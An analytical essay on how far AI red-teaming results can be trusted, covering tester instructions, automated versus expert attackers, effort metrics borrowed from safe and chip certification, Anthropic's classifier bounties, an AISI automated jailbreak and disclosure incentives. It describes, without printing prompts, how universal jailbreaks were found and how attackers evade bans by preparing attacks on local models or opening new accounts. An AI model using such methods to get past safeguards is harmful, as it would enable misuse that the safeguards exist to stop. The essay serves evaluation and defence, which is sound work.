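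These numbers are about AI attackers, and people may respond differently. The findings on examples and definitions are also shaky, because they depend on only five original sets of instructions, which differed in other ways. The main recommendation still seems sound. A developer that reports a success rate should also report the instructions, because testers asked about one kind of harm may never have looked for another.

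Anecdotal evidence suggests that instructions matter for people. In an article for CSET, a winner of the red-teaming challenge at DEF CON recalls that the organisers changed the instructions on the second day. They added a harder level and required all submissions to be in English, because the judges had trouble grading Japanese and Korean. A contestant who was excellent at finding failures in Korean would have been unable to submit them in that language, so the judges' skills limited the result as well as the contestants' skills.

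### Do experts find new weaknesses?

Timm and colleagues concluded that their expert improved attacks on weak points that random search had already found. They ranked the ten combinations of model and subject area for Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro by how often attacks succeeded. Random and expert attacks produced almost the same ranking, with a correlation of 0.93, where 1 would mean identical rankings. If this held in general, a developer could find most of its models' weak areas with software and use experts mainly to learn how serious those weaknesses were.

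The evidence does not support so strong a conclusion. The expert had to use the same 67 techniques as the random search, and so could not invent new ones. The correlation also compares whole subject areas. A model that was weak in chemistry under random attack was also weak in chemistry under expert attack, but the two searches could have found quite different flaws. The correlation also leaves out the two strongest models, because neither search found a universal jailbreak for them.

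Results from the prompt injection competition suggest the opposite. Dziemian and colleagues identified five families of nearly identical attacks that worked across several models and scenarios. One person wrote all 63 attacks in the largest family, which worked on nine models and in 21 of the 41 scenarios. Three other people each wrote one of the next three families. For some models, the number of successes rose sharply around the time such an attack appeared. Without those four people, the organisers might have concluded that the models had no such common weakness. However, Dziemian and colleagues warn that entrants may have drawn on familiar techniques, so the ideas may not have been original.

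Nasr and colleagues fall in between. They say they needed no fundamentally new kind of attack, only existing ideas applied carefully to each defence. Yet their work exposed weaknesses that had not shown up at all in the tests the defences had passed.

Together, the studies suggest that the value of expertise depends on how well the model is defended. Known techniques already work against a weakly defended model, and an expert mostly makes them work more often. Those techniques largely fail against a well-defended model, so an attacker needs either a new idea or a patient adaptation of an old one. The developer of such a model most needs testers who can supply these, and a count of hours or prompts doesn't show whether the red team included any.

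### Skill from a machine

An unskilled attacker may no longer need an expert if software can do the expert's part. In *Adaptive Adversaries*, Jain, Hartmann and Li had leading AI models attack other AI models in 21 scenarios without human help. The attackers succeeded at most 1 per cent of the time on the first attempt. With 15 rounds to study the target's responses and adjust, they succeeded between 8.3 and 19 per cent of the time, depending on the target. Their attacks also differed greatly from those in existing collections, so the models were not just repeating published examples.

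AI attackers have different strengths, as people do. Together, three of them found up to 2.4 times as many distinct successful attacks as the best one alone. So a developer that tests with only one AI attacker, particularly its own, may miss much of what an adversary could find by using several.

The best evidence that software can replace human skill comes from Nasr and colleagues, whose automated search beat two of the three people who tried every scenario. That search used Gemini 2.5 Pro, a model from 2025, to devise its attacks, and stronger models probably make stronger attackers. When Feffer and colleagues repeated their experiment with a leading model as the attacker, all the success rates rose. The finding that human crowds outperform software may not hold for much longer, if it still does.

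An unskilled person would face some obstacles. Someone has to build the attacking software, and FAR.AI's low prices apply only to people who have its tools. But once someone publishes a good tool, its users need little of the skill that went into it. Many commercial models also frequently refuse to help, so Timm and colleagues had to use openly available models to rate their harmful requests. They also used a jailbroken open model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, to write such requests, which shows how easily a determined person can get round such refusals.

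Software can supply knowledge of attacks and, by probing the target, some knowledge of the target itself. It is less clear how well software can replace knowledge of the dangerous subject, which a person may need to recognise a wrong answer or carry out a correct one.

Because unskilled people can now use attack software, a professional red team's failure to break a system is weaker evidence that less skilled adversaries would also fail. The red team should be compared with an unskilled person using the best software available. That person may be the stronger attacker if the red team worked mainly by hand or with last year's tools.

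## Effort: how long and at what cost the attack was tried

What a red team's failed attack shows depends on how much effort went into it, so a developer should report that effort along with the result. Two older fields, safe and computer chip certification, include effort in their ratings.

### Minutes for safes

Burglary-resistant safes in the United States carry ratings under UL 687, ULSE's *Standard for Burglary-Resistant Safes* (2005), which includes classes such as TL-15 and TL-30. "TL" stands for "tool", and the number is how many minutes of net working time the safe must resist an attack, according to the retailer Safe & Vault Store. For a TL-30 rating, two testers get 30 minutes with a listed set of tools, according to American Security Safes' *A TL Rated Safe Guide*.

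The highest class listed in a UL bulletin (2009) is TXTL-60X6, for safes that resist tools, torches and explosives. Testers attack the body and door of a safe in that class, but only the door and front face of an ordinary TL-30 safe. The TL-30 rating therefore doesn't measure how long a thief would take to get in through the back.

The testers might have opened a TL-30 safe if they had kept going for 40 minutes, so its owner has to make sure that guards or police would arrive sooner.

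### Points for chips and software

The Common Criteria (2022), an international set of rules for certifying the security of chips and software, measure more than time. Evaluators score an attack on five factors:

| Factor | Points |
|---|---|
| Time to find and carry out the attack | Up to a day 0, a week 1, two weeks 2, one month 4, two months 7, three 10, four 13, five 15, six 17, longer 19 |
| Expertise | Layman 0, proficient 3, expert 6, experts in several fields 8 |
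| Knowledge of the target | Public 0, restricted 3, sensitive 7, critical 11 |
| Window of opportunity | Unlimited access 0, easy 1, moderate 4, difficult 10 |
| Equipment | Standard 0, specialised 4, bespoke 7, several bespoke kinds 9 |

The total shows how strong an attacker has to be. Up to 9 points is Basic, 10 to 13 Enhanced-Basic, 14 to 19 Moderate, 20 to 24 High, and anything above that is Beyond High. The developer chooses a level in advance, and the product fails if any attack at or below that level succeeds. The Swedish certification body FMV says an evaluation against Basic attackers would not consider attacks that require Moderate strength. A buyer can therefore see which attackers the evaluators left out, which reports on AI red-teaming rarely make clear.

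Suppose an expert finds a universal jailbreak for an AI model in three weeks, using only public information. The expert writes special attack software and uses 20 accounts, because the developer keeps banning them. The time scores 4, the expertise 6 and the public information 0. If we treat each account as a sample of the product, access is moderate and scores 4. The software counts as specialised equipment and also scores 4. The total is 18, so the model would pass an evaluation against Enhanced-Basic attackers but fail one against Moderate attackers.

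The expert might then publish the software. The general table has no separate score for people who reuse an attack, but the version for smartcards does. Evaluators using *Application of attack potential to smartcards and similar devices* (2025), a draft from the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, score finding an attack and repeating it separately, then add the two scores. On this scale, finding our jailbreak scores 3 for time, 5 for expertise, 1 for the accounts and 3 for the software, for a total of 12. A layman who downloads the software and breaks the model within an hour adds only 2 points, for standard equipment. The total of 14 is below the 16 that a product needs for any rating.

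The smartcard method seems the better guide for AI, because a jailbreak is easy to copy. But neither scale is precise. According to the Common Criteria method, its values are "not mathematically proven" and may need adjusting for particular technologies. The time factor may need adjusting soon. In slides from May 2026, a working group of the industry association GlobalPlatform (2026) listed "Agentic AI" as a new topic under the time needed to find and exploit a flaw. If an AI agent could do our expert's three weeks of work in a day, the attack would score 4 points lower even though the product had not changed.

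### Thousands of hours against Anthropic's classifiers

Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers are filters meant mainly to block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes a test of an early version. The researchers invited 405 people through HackerOne, gave them ten forbidden questions and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. Nobody got answers to all ten questions with even half the detail an unprotected model would give, and nobody got more than six answers about as detailed as the unprotected model's.

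Nobody had timed the participants, so Sharma and colleagues estimated their effort from usage logs, at a mean of 4,720 hours (90 per cent confidence interval 3,242 to 7,417). The early version they attacked refused far more requests than later ones. The researchers also built a more practical version, which refused only an extra 0.38 per cent of ordinary traffic, but they tested it with automated attacks. The hours of human effort are therefore evidence about the stricter early version rather than the practical one.

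A large total can also come from many people who each spent little time. If all 405 had taken part equally, each would have worked for less than 12 hours. Some surely did much more, but a crowd of part-time testers could easily miss a jailbreak that takes one person 100 hours of sustained work.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports jailbreaks of this kind, found in tests of newer versions. The older system checked requests and answers separately. A second system read each answer together with the request, and a third did the same in two stages to save money, with a cheap filter passing suspicious cases to a better one. Red-teamers tried to get harmful answers to eight target questions. An attack counted as a "high-risk vulnerability" if it got such answers to more than five of them, with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give.

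| System | Requests sent | High-risk vulnerabilities | Per thousand requests | Time to discovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older system | 695,000 | 13 | 0.019 | 27 hours on average, for the four that answered every question |
| Second system | 226,000 | 2 | 0.009 | 100 hours, for the one that answered every question |
| Two-stage system | 569,000 | 5 | 0.009 | 33 hours on average, for all five |

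The second and third systems were equally strong when measured by requests, but the second seems about three times as strong when measured by hours. However, the two figures for hours are for different kinds of success, and one of them comes from a single jailbreak. The red-teamers also reported their own hours, and Anthropic changed the questions and rewards before testing the third system.

Even the improvement over the older system could be due to chance. If the first two systems were equally strong, so that the 15 vulnerabilities fell at random among the 921,000 requests, the second would still have had two or fewer about a quarter of the time.

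Cunningham and colleagues then built a fourth system for commercial use and had people attack it for over 1,700 hours. Nobody found a jailbreak that got the system to answer all eight questions in about as much detail as an unprotected model. If every hour had the same small chance of success, we could be 95 per cent confident that finding such a jailbreak takes more than about 570 hours on average. But an attacker's hundredth hour is probably more likely to succeed than a newcomer's first, so the true average for a persistent expert could be lower.

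No jailbreak from the bounty programme got the third system to answer all the programme's questions in full detail. Expert red-teamers outside the programme did find universal jailbreaks, though this took substantial effort and automated tools, as Cunningham and colleagues report in a footnote. A developer who relied on the bounty programme alone could have reported 569,000 requests without a complete break.

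### How long it takes the UK institute

The UK's AISI often reports how long its experts took to succeed, which is more informative than the number of hours they spent without success. In February 2026, *Boundary Point Jailbreaking* stated that AISI's red team had developed jailbreaks against every model it had tested over two years, though some safeguards now took more time and expertise to break.

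The institute's experts found a universal jailbreak for one model in about 10 minutes, but needed over seven hours for another released some months later. That is more than 40 times as long, but still less than one working day. In spring 2026, they needed about six hours for an OpenAI model.

The later fall from seven hours to six does not show that safeguards got worse, because the models came from different tests and the testers may have improved in the meantime. A series like this measures the difference between the attackers' progress and the defenders', so a flat line could mean that both improved quickly.

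In November 2026, AISI reported a case study in which the choice of attacks could make a test of an AI monitor misleading. A count of hours can mislead for the same reason, since a team can spend many of them on attacks that were unlikely to work.

The number of hours spent attacking a system became harder to interpret when an automated method got past Anthropic's classifiers. By AISI's account, people had attacked those classifiers for over 3,700 hours with only one complete success. The successful automated run cost about $330 and took 660,000 queries. AISI had spent months developing the method, and a researcher at a leading company needed several weeks to reproduce it, even with help.

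It is therefore unclear how long the attack took, since it could be months for the first team, weeks for the second, and very little human time for anyone who later gets working software. ENISA deals with this for smartcards by letting the certification authority set a date after which evaluators no longer award points for inventing a known method. AI developers need a similar rule, because once attackers can obtain an automated method, thousands of hours of testing without it are poor evidence of how long the safeguards will last.

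### Why the units disagree

The human testers of Anthropic's older system sent 695,000 requests, about as many as the automated attack. But at $50 an hour, the 4,720 hours people spent on the first classifier test would cost $236,000, about 700 times as much as the automated run. Timm and colleagues also estimate the dollar cost of jailbreaks, but their estimates cover requests, not the labour of building the tools.

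How long a given number of requests takes depends partly on the defender. The Common Criteria method gives the example of a terminal with a secret code of at least four digits. In the worst case there are 5,026 possible codes, and an attacker needs 2,513 guesses on average. A lock limits the attacker to about one guess a minute, so these guesses take roughly 42 hours. If the terminal allowed a thousand guesses a minute, they would take less than three minutes.

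*Risk Under Pressure* (Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues, 2026) instead measures effort in computation. The idea comes from cryptography, where the "work factor" is the amount of computing needed to break a system. A model with *N* parameters needs about 2*NL* arithmetic operations to process *L* tokens, the short pieces of text that a language model reads and writes. The paper adds up these operations for every model the attack uses, then plots the share of successful attacks against the total.

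They tested ten small open models with three kinds of attack: a cheap one that reuses templates, one in which a second AI model rewrites the request, and an expensive one that needs access to the target's parameters. Each attack could make up to ten attempts per request. The table shows four of the models, with the computation in trillions of operations:

| Model | Attack | Success rate after ten attempts | Computation to reach 50% success |
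|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu 3, before safety training | Template | 100% | 9.2 |
| | Parameter-based | 100% | 59.3 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Template | 94% | 22.8 |
| | Rewriting | 97% | 38.9 |
| Qwen3 4B | Template | 86% | 21.2 |
| | Parameter-based | 36% | Not reached |
| Qwen3 4B SafeRL | Template | 83% | 24.5 |
| | Parameter-based | 67% | 189.0 |

On Tulu 3 the two attacks succeed equally often, but one needs more than six times as much computation. The order reverses on Qwen2.5 7B, where the rewriting attack succeeds slightly more often but the template attack reaches 50 per cent success with much less computation. The rewriting attack therefore suits an attacker who can make only ten attempts, and the template attack suits one who is short of computing power.

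The choice of attack also affects which model looks safer. SafeRL, a version of Qwen3 4B with extra safety training, is a little harder to break than the original with templates but much easier to break with the parameter-based attack. Ehghaghi and colleagues think this is because the training used attacks in ordinary language. Even with templates alone, the computation needed to break SafeRL varied about fivefold between kinds of harm, so a single figure for a whole model can obscure how easy some kinds of harm are to elicit.

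Measuring effort by computation can mislead, because a larger model needs more operations to answer anything and so can look harder to break without being harder to fool. When Ehghaghi and colleagues moved from a Qwen2.5 model with half a billion parameters to one with seven billion, the computation needed for the parameter-based attack rose 20-fold. The model had grown about 15-fold, so most of the increase came from its size. An outsider who attacks a commercial service also pays the company's price per request, however much computation the request uses. The researchers note that real constraints such as delay and memory may matter too, and that they did not test attacks adapted to particular defences.

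*Fair ASR* (2026) proposes comparing attacks at the same number of calls to the target. It argues that using the same test requests and judge isn't enough if each attack keeps its own search settings. I would report the number of calls when the developer can see and limit them, and the amount of computation when the attacker controls the model.

A developer that publishes only one unit can choose the one that makes its product look best.

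### A short test and a long product life

ENISA suggests about three person-months of testing for a new smartcard chip at the highest level, and says an evaluator is unlikely to spend more than three months on the attack. A generation of cards may stay in use for three to five years, so criminals have far longer than the laboratory. iTeh Standards' *Fixed-time cybersecurity evaluation methodology for ICT products* (2022) is a European standard for evaluations of fixed length that laboratories can use for several kinds of product.

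ENISA lets evaluators make up some of the difference by extrapolating. An evaluator who has found a way into a chip can estimate that the full attack would take over four months, but has to justify the estimate with measurements, not with intuition or a lucky success. This works when the remaining steps are predictable, such as repeating a measurement many times. It would be much harder to estimate the time needed for a jailbreak that depends on an idea nobody has had yet.

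Plotting success against effort gives some idea of whether more time would have helped. In one experiment, Ehghaghi and colleagues prepared attacks on a small model and then used them on a larger one. The success rate rose quickly, then levelled off at about 15 per cent. A tester who stopped early and assumed the rise would continue would have greatly overestimated the eventual success rate. A tester who stops early could also underestimate an attack that achieves nothing for weeks and then suddenly works.

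Very soon after a model's release, the public can also spend more time attacking it than the developer's testers did. If 200 people each attack a new model for ten hours in its first week, their 2,000 hours will exceed the 1,700 hours in the test of Anthropic's commercial classifiers. These people may accomplish less per hour, since they duplicate one another's work and don't all know the subject, but more people can keep joining.

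### When delay is enough

A safeguard can be useful even if someone could eventually break it. A safe that holds for 30 minutes is good enough if the alarm brings the police in 10. Similarly, an AI company can watch for people who repeatedly trigger its filters and ban them before they find a way through.

The rules for chips take into account how long a stolen key stays useful. In the Common Criteria method, an attack that takes two weeks is not exploitable if the owner changes the secret key every week. In ENISA's examples, an attack that takes a week is of no practical use if the bank cancels a lost card's keys within days, but an attack that takes a year may still be useful if the card contains a key for the whole system.

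An ordinary account with an AI company resembles the first card, and a universal jailbreak resembles the second. The company has to detect and block the method, because banning the person who found it doesn't stop others from using it.

Bans would have made the automated attack on Anthropic's classifiers much harder. AISI developed and ran it on accounts that were exempt from bans, and notes that repeated alarms would probably have got ordinary accounts closed. An attack that needs 660,000 requests is cheap, but it is hard to hide from a company that looks for patterns across many conversations. So for safeguards that rely on bans, I think the number of suspicious requests may be a better measure of effort than cost.

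Attackers can reduce the number of failed attempts a developer sees by doing their early work elsewhere. Ehghaghi and colleagues prepared attacks on a small model running on their own computers, where no other company could have seen the failures. Most of those attacks failed on the larger model, but the experiment shows that attackers can prepare this way. They can also open new accounts or buy a jailbreak from someone else. Delaying an attack protects the public only if the developer can detect it and respond before it causes harm.

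### Turning hours into a risk estimate

Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025) show in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* how a developer could decide whether the delay is long enough. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system's risk is below a stated limit. Theirs concerns a hypothetical company whose AI assistant could help novices cause large-scale harm. They define a novice as someone with little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000 to spend, and they count only attempts that take more than two weeks.

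Experts first write a representative set of harmful requests. Each red-teamer then tries to get useful answers to them, and the developer records how many requests the red-teamer has succeeded on over time. This produces a curve for each tester, which is much more informative than total hours.

Constantly banning the red-teamers would waste their time, so the developer tells them when it would have banned them and adds a penalty to their recorded time. A separate team measures how long it takes to get around the identity checks and open a new account. That team cannot try illegal methods, so experts estimate how long those would take.

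The developer then estimates the expected harm per year:

*R* = *a* × *D* × ∫ *p*(*t*) *f*(*t*) d*t*

Here *a* is the number of attempts per year, *D* the damage from a successful one, *p*(*t*) the chance of success after time *t*, and *f*(*t*) the distribution of how long novices persist. The developer calculates this with and without the assistant, and the difference is the risk the assistant adds.

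The red team's results enter the calculation through *p*(*t*). If a novice makes *Q* requests a day, *r* requests take *r*/*Q* days on an unprotected assistant. With safeguards, they take *r*/*Q* + *E*(*r*) days, where *E*(*r*) is the time needed to get round the safeguards. Clymer and colleagues assume that the novice makes the same progress with safeguards as without them, only later.

As an invented example, suppose there are ten attempts a year, and that 80 per cent of novices give up after one month and the rest after three. Suppose also that, with an unprotected assistant, a novice has a 1 per cent chance of success after one month and a 5 per cent chance after three. We would then expect 10 × (0.8 × 0.01 + 0.2 × 0.05) = 0.18 successes a year.

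Suppose the red team needed two extra days to get round the safeguards for every day of ordinary use. A novice who works for three months then makes only as much progress as one would in a month without safeguards, so the chance of success is 1 per cent. A novice who stops after one month has made ten days' progress, with a chance of perhaps 0.1 per cent. The expected number of successes falls to 10 × (0.8 × 0.001 + 0.2 × 0.01) = 0.028. If there would be 0.01 successes a year with no assistant at all, the assistant adds 0.17 a year without safeguards and 0.018 with them. At $1 billion per success, the expected damage it adds is $170 million a year without safeguards and $18 million with them, which the developer can compare with its limit.

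The calculation estimates how much the extra effort would deter attackers, which a count of hours alone doesn't show. Two extra days may deter someone who would give up after a month but barely affect someone prepared to work for years. But the estimate depends on guesses about how many people will try and how long they will persist. Clymer and colleagues call it a "toy model with highly uncertain parameters", but think it is still generally more useful than no model. That seems right, provided the developer shows how much the result changes when the guesses change.

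The safety case also requires each red-teamer to be, on average, more competent than a novice, and adequately equipped and motivated. This is much easier to defend than a claim that the testers are as good as any adversary, but it means the argument covers only novices. A developer worried about an intelligence service would need a different argument.

Because a novice can use an expert's jailbreak, Clymer and colleagues have the red team keep working after release, searching the internet and buying jailbreaks as real users might. If the estimated risk is about to exceed the limit, the developer has one month to improve the safeguards or restrict access. In one simulation, the risk took three months to cross the limit after a universal jailbreak appeared, because the novices needed time to carry out their plans. Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that a month would be too slow for harm that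 takes only days to cause.

The model is most fragile when the attacker's time no longer matters. If someone publishes a universal jailbreak that works immediately, *E*(*r*) falls almost to zero, and the added risk in the example eventually rises more than ninefold, from 0.018 to 0.17 successes a year, regardless of how many hours the red team spent before release.

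## Incentives: what testers gain from finding or missing a failure

A red team with enough skill and time to break a system may still report no failures because its members don't want to find one, a manager stops the attack, or someone leaves the result out of the report. A pass is informative only if the testers wanted to find a failure and were free to look for one and report it.

Leaving even a few failures out of a report makes a clean report much weaker evidence of safety. The stronger team in Kaur's example breaks 90 per cent of unsafe systems and 10 per cent of acceptable ones, so it is nine times as likely to find no break in an acceptable system as in an unsafe one. If one break in ten never reaches the report, the team will report breaking 81 per cent of unsafe systems and 9 per cent of acceptable ones. A clean report is then only 4.8 times as likely for an acceptable system (0.91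 divided by 0.19). If half the breaks are left out, the ratio falls to 1.7. Readers can't see what is missing from the report, so they have to consider what the testers and their employers stood to gain.

### Who suffers if the tester misses something

A test pilot is aboard the aircraft and may die of a fault the team has overlooked. This is a strong reason to look carefully, but mainly for faults that endanger test pilots. A fault that experts handle easily may never put them at risk, even if it later kills line pilots and their passengers. Boeing's pilots judged the hazard of MCAS in a simulator, where a wrong judgement could not hurt them. A manufacturer's test pilot also works for a company with a delivery schedule, and a fault that requires a redesign will delay deliveries.

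A red-teamer who misses a jailbreak loses very little. The harm falls on strangers, perhaps months later, and it would be hard to prove that the tester should have found it. A contractor on a fixed fee earns the same whether or not it finds a failure, and may want more work from the company whose product it is testing.

Contractors do not necessarily hold back, since customers have little reason to hire a firm that never finds anything. Developers also have good reason to want testers to find flaws before criminals do. But that motive is probably weakest just before a launch, when a serious flaw is most expensive to fix.

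### When managers want the defenders to win

For *Organization Matters* (2025), Ren, Cheon and Li interviewed 17 people in China who red-teamed generative AI or worked closely with people who did. Ten worked for technology companies, including two who tested other firms' systems under contract.

One of these contract testers recalled that by the fifth day of a test, his boss was hinting that the defenders should win, because it would save trouble later. The other tester's team found it could interrupt the core functions of a weather-forecasting system, and managers ordered the team to stop. "They want the blue team to win," he said, meaning the defenders.

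The timing of the tests made such pressure more likely. Eleven participants said that red-teaming began only after developers had built the software, and four said it sometimes came just before release. By then, a serious finding could require expensive changes and delay the product. The testers were often in a poor position to insist on changes. One project had six junior testers and 17 senior engineers on the defending side, and another red team consisted of four part-time interns.

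A company can also pass a test by narrowing it. One participant's team at a social media company checked an AI system's output only against lists of keywords. An engineer at an e-commerce company said the company aimed to be the second least compliant firm in its industry, because regulators would go after the least compliant one.

Ren and colleagues recruited people through social networks and referrals, so their interviews cannot show how common this pressure is and are weak evidence about the large American developers. But they do show that a system can pass because a manager called off the attack. An aircraft maker might be tempted to do the same, but FAA pilots repeat some of its tests.

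### What a prize can buy

One remedy is to pay testers for the failures they find instead of the hours they work, so that a tester who finds nothing earns nothing. *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* (Kahn, 2026) describes the largest recent example, which Gray Swan opened in October 2026. It offered $300,000 in prizes for hijacking AI agents, with new scenarios each week until 2 November. Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and Reflection AI sponsored it.

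Gray Swan's online community has about 15,000 members, so the prize money comes to about $20 per member. Far fewer people probably entered, and the best entrants can also earn an invitation to work on real testing projects. Still, Gray Swan's chief executive told Kahn that the pool of people able and willing to attack leading models has shrunk because the work now takes more technical skill.

Stronger safeguards also make a fixed bounty less attractive. Suppose an expert expects a 5 per cent chance of finding a universal jailbreak in 100 hours, and the bounty is $15,000, the most that Anthropic offered in its first classifier test. The expected pay is $7.50 an hour. If better safeguards reduce the chance to 1 per cent, the expected pay falls to $1.50 an hour. To raise it to $50 an hour at those odds, the developer would have to offer a bounty of $500,000. If a bounty programme receives no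 reports, the product may therefore be very secure, or the programme may have failed to attract the best hunters.

A criminal who expected to make $1 million from the same jailbreak would be working for an expected $100 an hour. Other adversaries don't need pay. *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026) cites reports that the terrorist group Boko Haram trains its members in jailbreaking to help them design explosives and plan attacks. A low hourly return will not discourage such people, so even if a bounty attracts many professional hunters, the hunters may be less persistent than these adversaries.

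### Nowhere safe to report

Someone who finds a jailbreak also needs a way to report it. Rich Barton-Cooper is a researcher who has found universal jailbreaks in several companies' models, and Adam Gleave runs FAR.AI, which tests models for developers and governments. According to their article, OpenAI and Anthropic are the only leading developers that offer a concrete route for reporting jailbreaks. Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceX's AI division either exclude jailbreaks from their programmes for reporting security flaws or have no such programme.

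In October 2025, Barton-Cooper emailed SpaceX's AI division, then called xAI, about a universal jailbreak that had produced instructions for a chemical weapon. He received only an automatic reply. A developer in this position could truthfully say it had confirmed no universal jailbreaks, but only because nobody had followed up on the report.

OpenAI and Anthropic pay for some jailbreaks that involve chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Researchers must first be accepted into the company's programme and sign a non-disclosure agreement, which can stop them from discussing a flaw even after the company has fixed it. It is unclear whether they may warn another company whose model has the same weakness. The developer decides how serious the finding is, using criteria that the researcher cannot see. Anthropic's newer programme for cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 pays nothing, but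 anyone can submit a finding without signing an agreement and publish it later at a time coordinated with Anthropic.

Developers have reasons to keep their programmes closed. Publishing a working jailbreak before the company has fixed it could help criminals. But secrecy also protects the company's reputation, and a written record of known dangers could help people who later sue it for negligence. Barton-Cooper and Gleave think this fear of liability may lead some developers to ignore reports.

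Researchers also face legal risks, because trying to obtain harmful answers usually breaks a developer's terms of use. A safe harbour is a promise not to punish people who test in good faith, but Barton-Cooper and Gleave warn that existing safe harbours may not clearly cover jailbreaks, since companies often exclude jailbreaks from their ordinary security programmes.

Their proposals mainly concern the agreements that researchers sign. An agreement could keep the exact prompts and harmful answers secret, but let the researcher describe the finding in general terms after a fix or a set period. It would also let the researcher tell governments and other affected developers. Developers would publish their criteria for severity and ideally let researchers appeal to an independent expert. In the longer term, a separate organisation would receive reports, grade them, inform every affected company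 and pay rewards from a fund the companies contribute to. It would be modelled on CERT/CC, which has coordinated reports of software flaws since 1988.

FAR.AI might gain influence or work from such a system, but the proposals are sensible. Better agreements would be the easiest to adopt, since each developer could change its own. They would not help a researcher who has not signed one. A safe harbour that explicitly covers jailbreaks would be more useful to that researcher.

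### The company that supplied both guards and attackers

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has tested the guards at nuclear power plants with mock attacks for decades. A team with simulated weapons tries to reach and disable vital safety equipment, and the guards try to stop it. A plant must be able to stop an attacking force with the size, training and weapons described in a confidential document, the "design basis threat". Unlike most AI red teams, the testers therefore have a defined adversary to imitate.

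By 1998, the NRC had tested 57 plants, and the attackers had achieved their objective at 27 of them, even though the owners had strengthened security before the tests (Lyman 2026, *The NRC is Regulating Nuclear Security like it's September 10, 2001*). Lyman, who works at the Union of Concerned Scientists and has long criticised the industry, says the owners then pushed the NRC to end the programme. The NRC ended it that summer, but reversed the decision after staff members took their objections to the press.

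In those years, many of the attackers were guards from the plant under test or from other plants. After the attacks of September 2001, the NRC wanted a better-trained team. *NRC's Oversight of the Force-on-Force Program* (Rivera, Raspa and Mulley, 2006), an inquiry by the agency's inspector general, found that the industry had worried that a single permanent team would over time become more skilled than the design basis threat.

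This was a reasonable concern, because a plant could then fail against attackers it had no duty to stop. But it came from the companies that a successful attack would embarrass. A skilled team can also hold back to imitate a weaker one, so the NRC could have addressed the concern without giving up the better team.

In December 2003, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission decided to let the nuclear industry supply the mock attackers for security tests at power plants. The industry's association, the Nuclear Energy Institute, hired Wackenhut, a security company that already guarded about half of the plants. Wackenhut's attackers would often face its own guards, so a win for the attackers could embarrass their employer. The watchdog group POGO called this "a blatant conflict of interest".

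In *Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, testimony to Congress for the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Wells (2004) also questioned whether the attackers would be independent. Wells described an investigation at Oak Ridge, a government nuclear site in Tennessee, where the company's guards had scored unusually well in a 2003 exercise. The guards had allegedly studied the attack plans in advance, disabled the sensors that recorded hits and put extra people on duty.

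The institute and Wackenhut promised that the head of the attack team would report directly to Wackenhut's chief executive, that the team would include guards from competing companies, and that nobody would attack the plant where they normally worked. Rivera and colleagues thought these steps were reasonable, but that nothing could guarantee complete separation between the attackers and the guards. The promises were voluntary, and the NRC could not enforce them. In March 2006, the manager responsible for keeping the two sides apart moved to another job within Wackenhut.

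The NRC kept control of other parts of the test. It chose the targets, approved the attack plans, had contractors follow the attackers and decided the result. The inspector general's staff watched exercises at three plants and saw no sign of cheating. In 2006, GAO reported smaller weaknesses in the exercises it had observed. For example, the attackers usually struck soon after the agreed starting time, and one employee made gestures that may have revealed that night's targets.

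At one plant, attackers entered the protected area in all three exercises, and the NRC could not confirm that the defences worked. The owner spent $37 million on security over the next six months, and the plant then passed a second inspection. So the exercises could still produce an unwelcome result, probably because the NRC chose the targets and judged the outcome. But if the plant's guards worked for a competitor, Wackenhut's attackers had no reason to go easy on them.

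In 2005, Congress made the exercises compulsory at least every three years and required the NRC to reduce conflicts of interest that could influence the results (NRC, *U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission Oversight of Mock Adversary Force*). *Options for a Long-Term Alternative* (Doane, 2019) considered replacing the industry's teams with an independent company or the West Virginia National Guard. NRC staff thought either could provide credible attackers but recommended keeping the industry's teams, partly because they were well established. The staff had seen no sign of an actual conflict of interest, but this is only moderately reassuring, because an observer may not notice an attacker who is holding back slightly.

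In April 2026, the commissioners decided to give plant owners more control (Safford, 2026, *Staff Requirements*). Owners will have a larger part in planning the attacks, and after the current three-year cycle they will run the exercises while the NRC observes. The NRC will also stop labeling the results with terms such as "effective" and "ineffective" (Nuclear News, 2026, *NRC approves overhaul of FOF inspections, baseline security programs*). An NRC official told the magazine that the attacks should be more realistic because owners know their plants best, and that both sides will learn more if they are not trying to win.

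Plant owners who fear a bad label have reason to hide weaknesses. But people who live nearby need to know whether the guards could stop an attack, and Lyman reports that 5 to 10 per cent of plants still fail each year. Removing the verdict may make the exercise better training but less useful as evidence. Owners will use their knowledge of their plants to make the attacks harder only if they want a hard test.

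### Was the Fable 5 jailbreak a break?

In June 2026, people with different interests disagreed about how important a jailbreak was, though they largely agreed on what the model had produced. Red teams had reported no universal jailbreak of Fable 5 before its release on 9 June, but within days Amazon researchers got the model to identify several software flaws and write code showing how to exploit one of them.

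According to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*, Amazon contacted administration officials on the evening of 11 June, and at least five other companies called that evening or the next morning. A source at Anthropic told Axios that the government phoned the company at 1 p.m. on 12 June, gave it 90 minutes to withdraw the model and offered no details of the threat.

At about 5.30 p.m., the White House sent a letter imposing export controls. These barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 or the less restricted Mythos 5, even if they lived in the United States or worked for Anthropic. The company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it shut off both models for everyone that night.

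Officials gave a different account. David Sacks, a White House adviser, said the administration had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and had acted only after he refused. Nolan (2026) reports in *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* that Amodei had argued in calls with officials that the bypass was narrow.

Anthropic later reproduced the demonstration with all eight other models it tried, including its own Claude Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. It concluded that Amazon had obtained only routine defensive help, of a kind the safeguards blocked as a precaution. The comparison is good evidence that the jailbreak gave attackers little they could not get elsewhere, but it does not show that the safeguards worked as intended, because they should have blocked the request.

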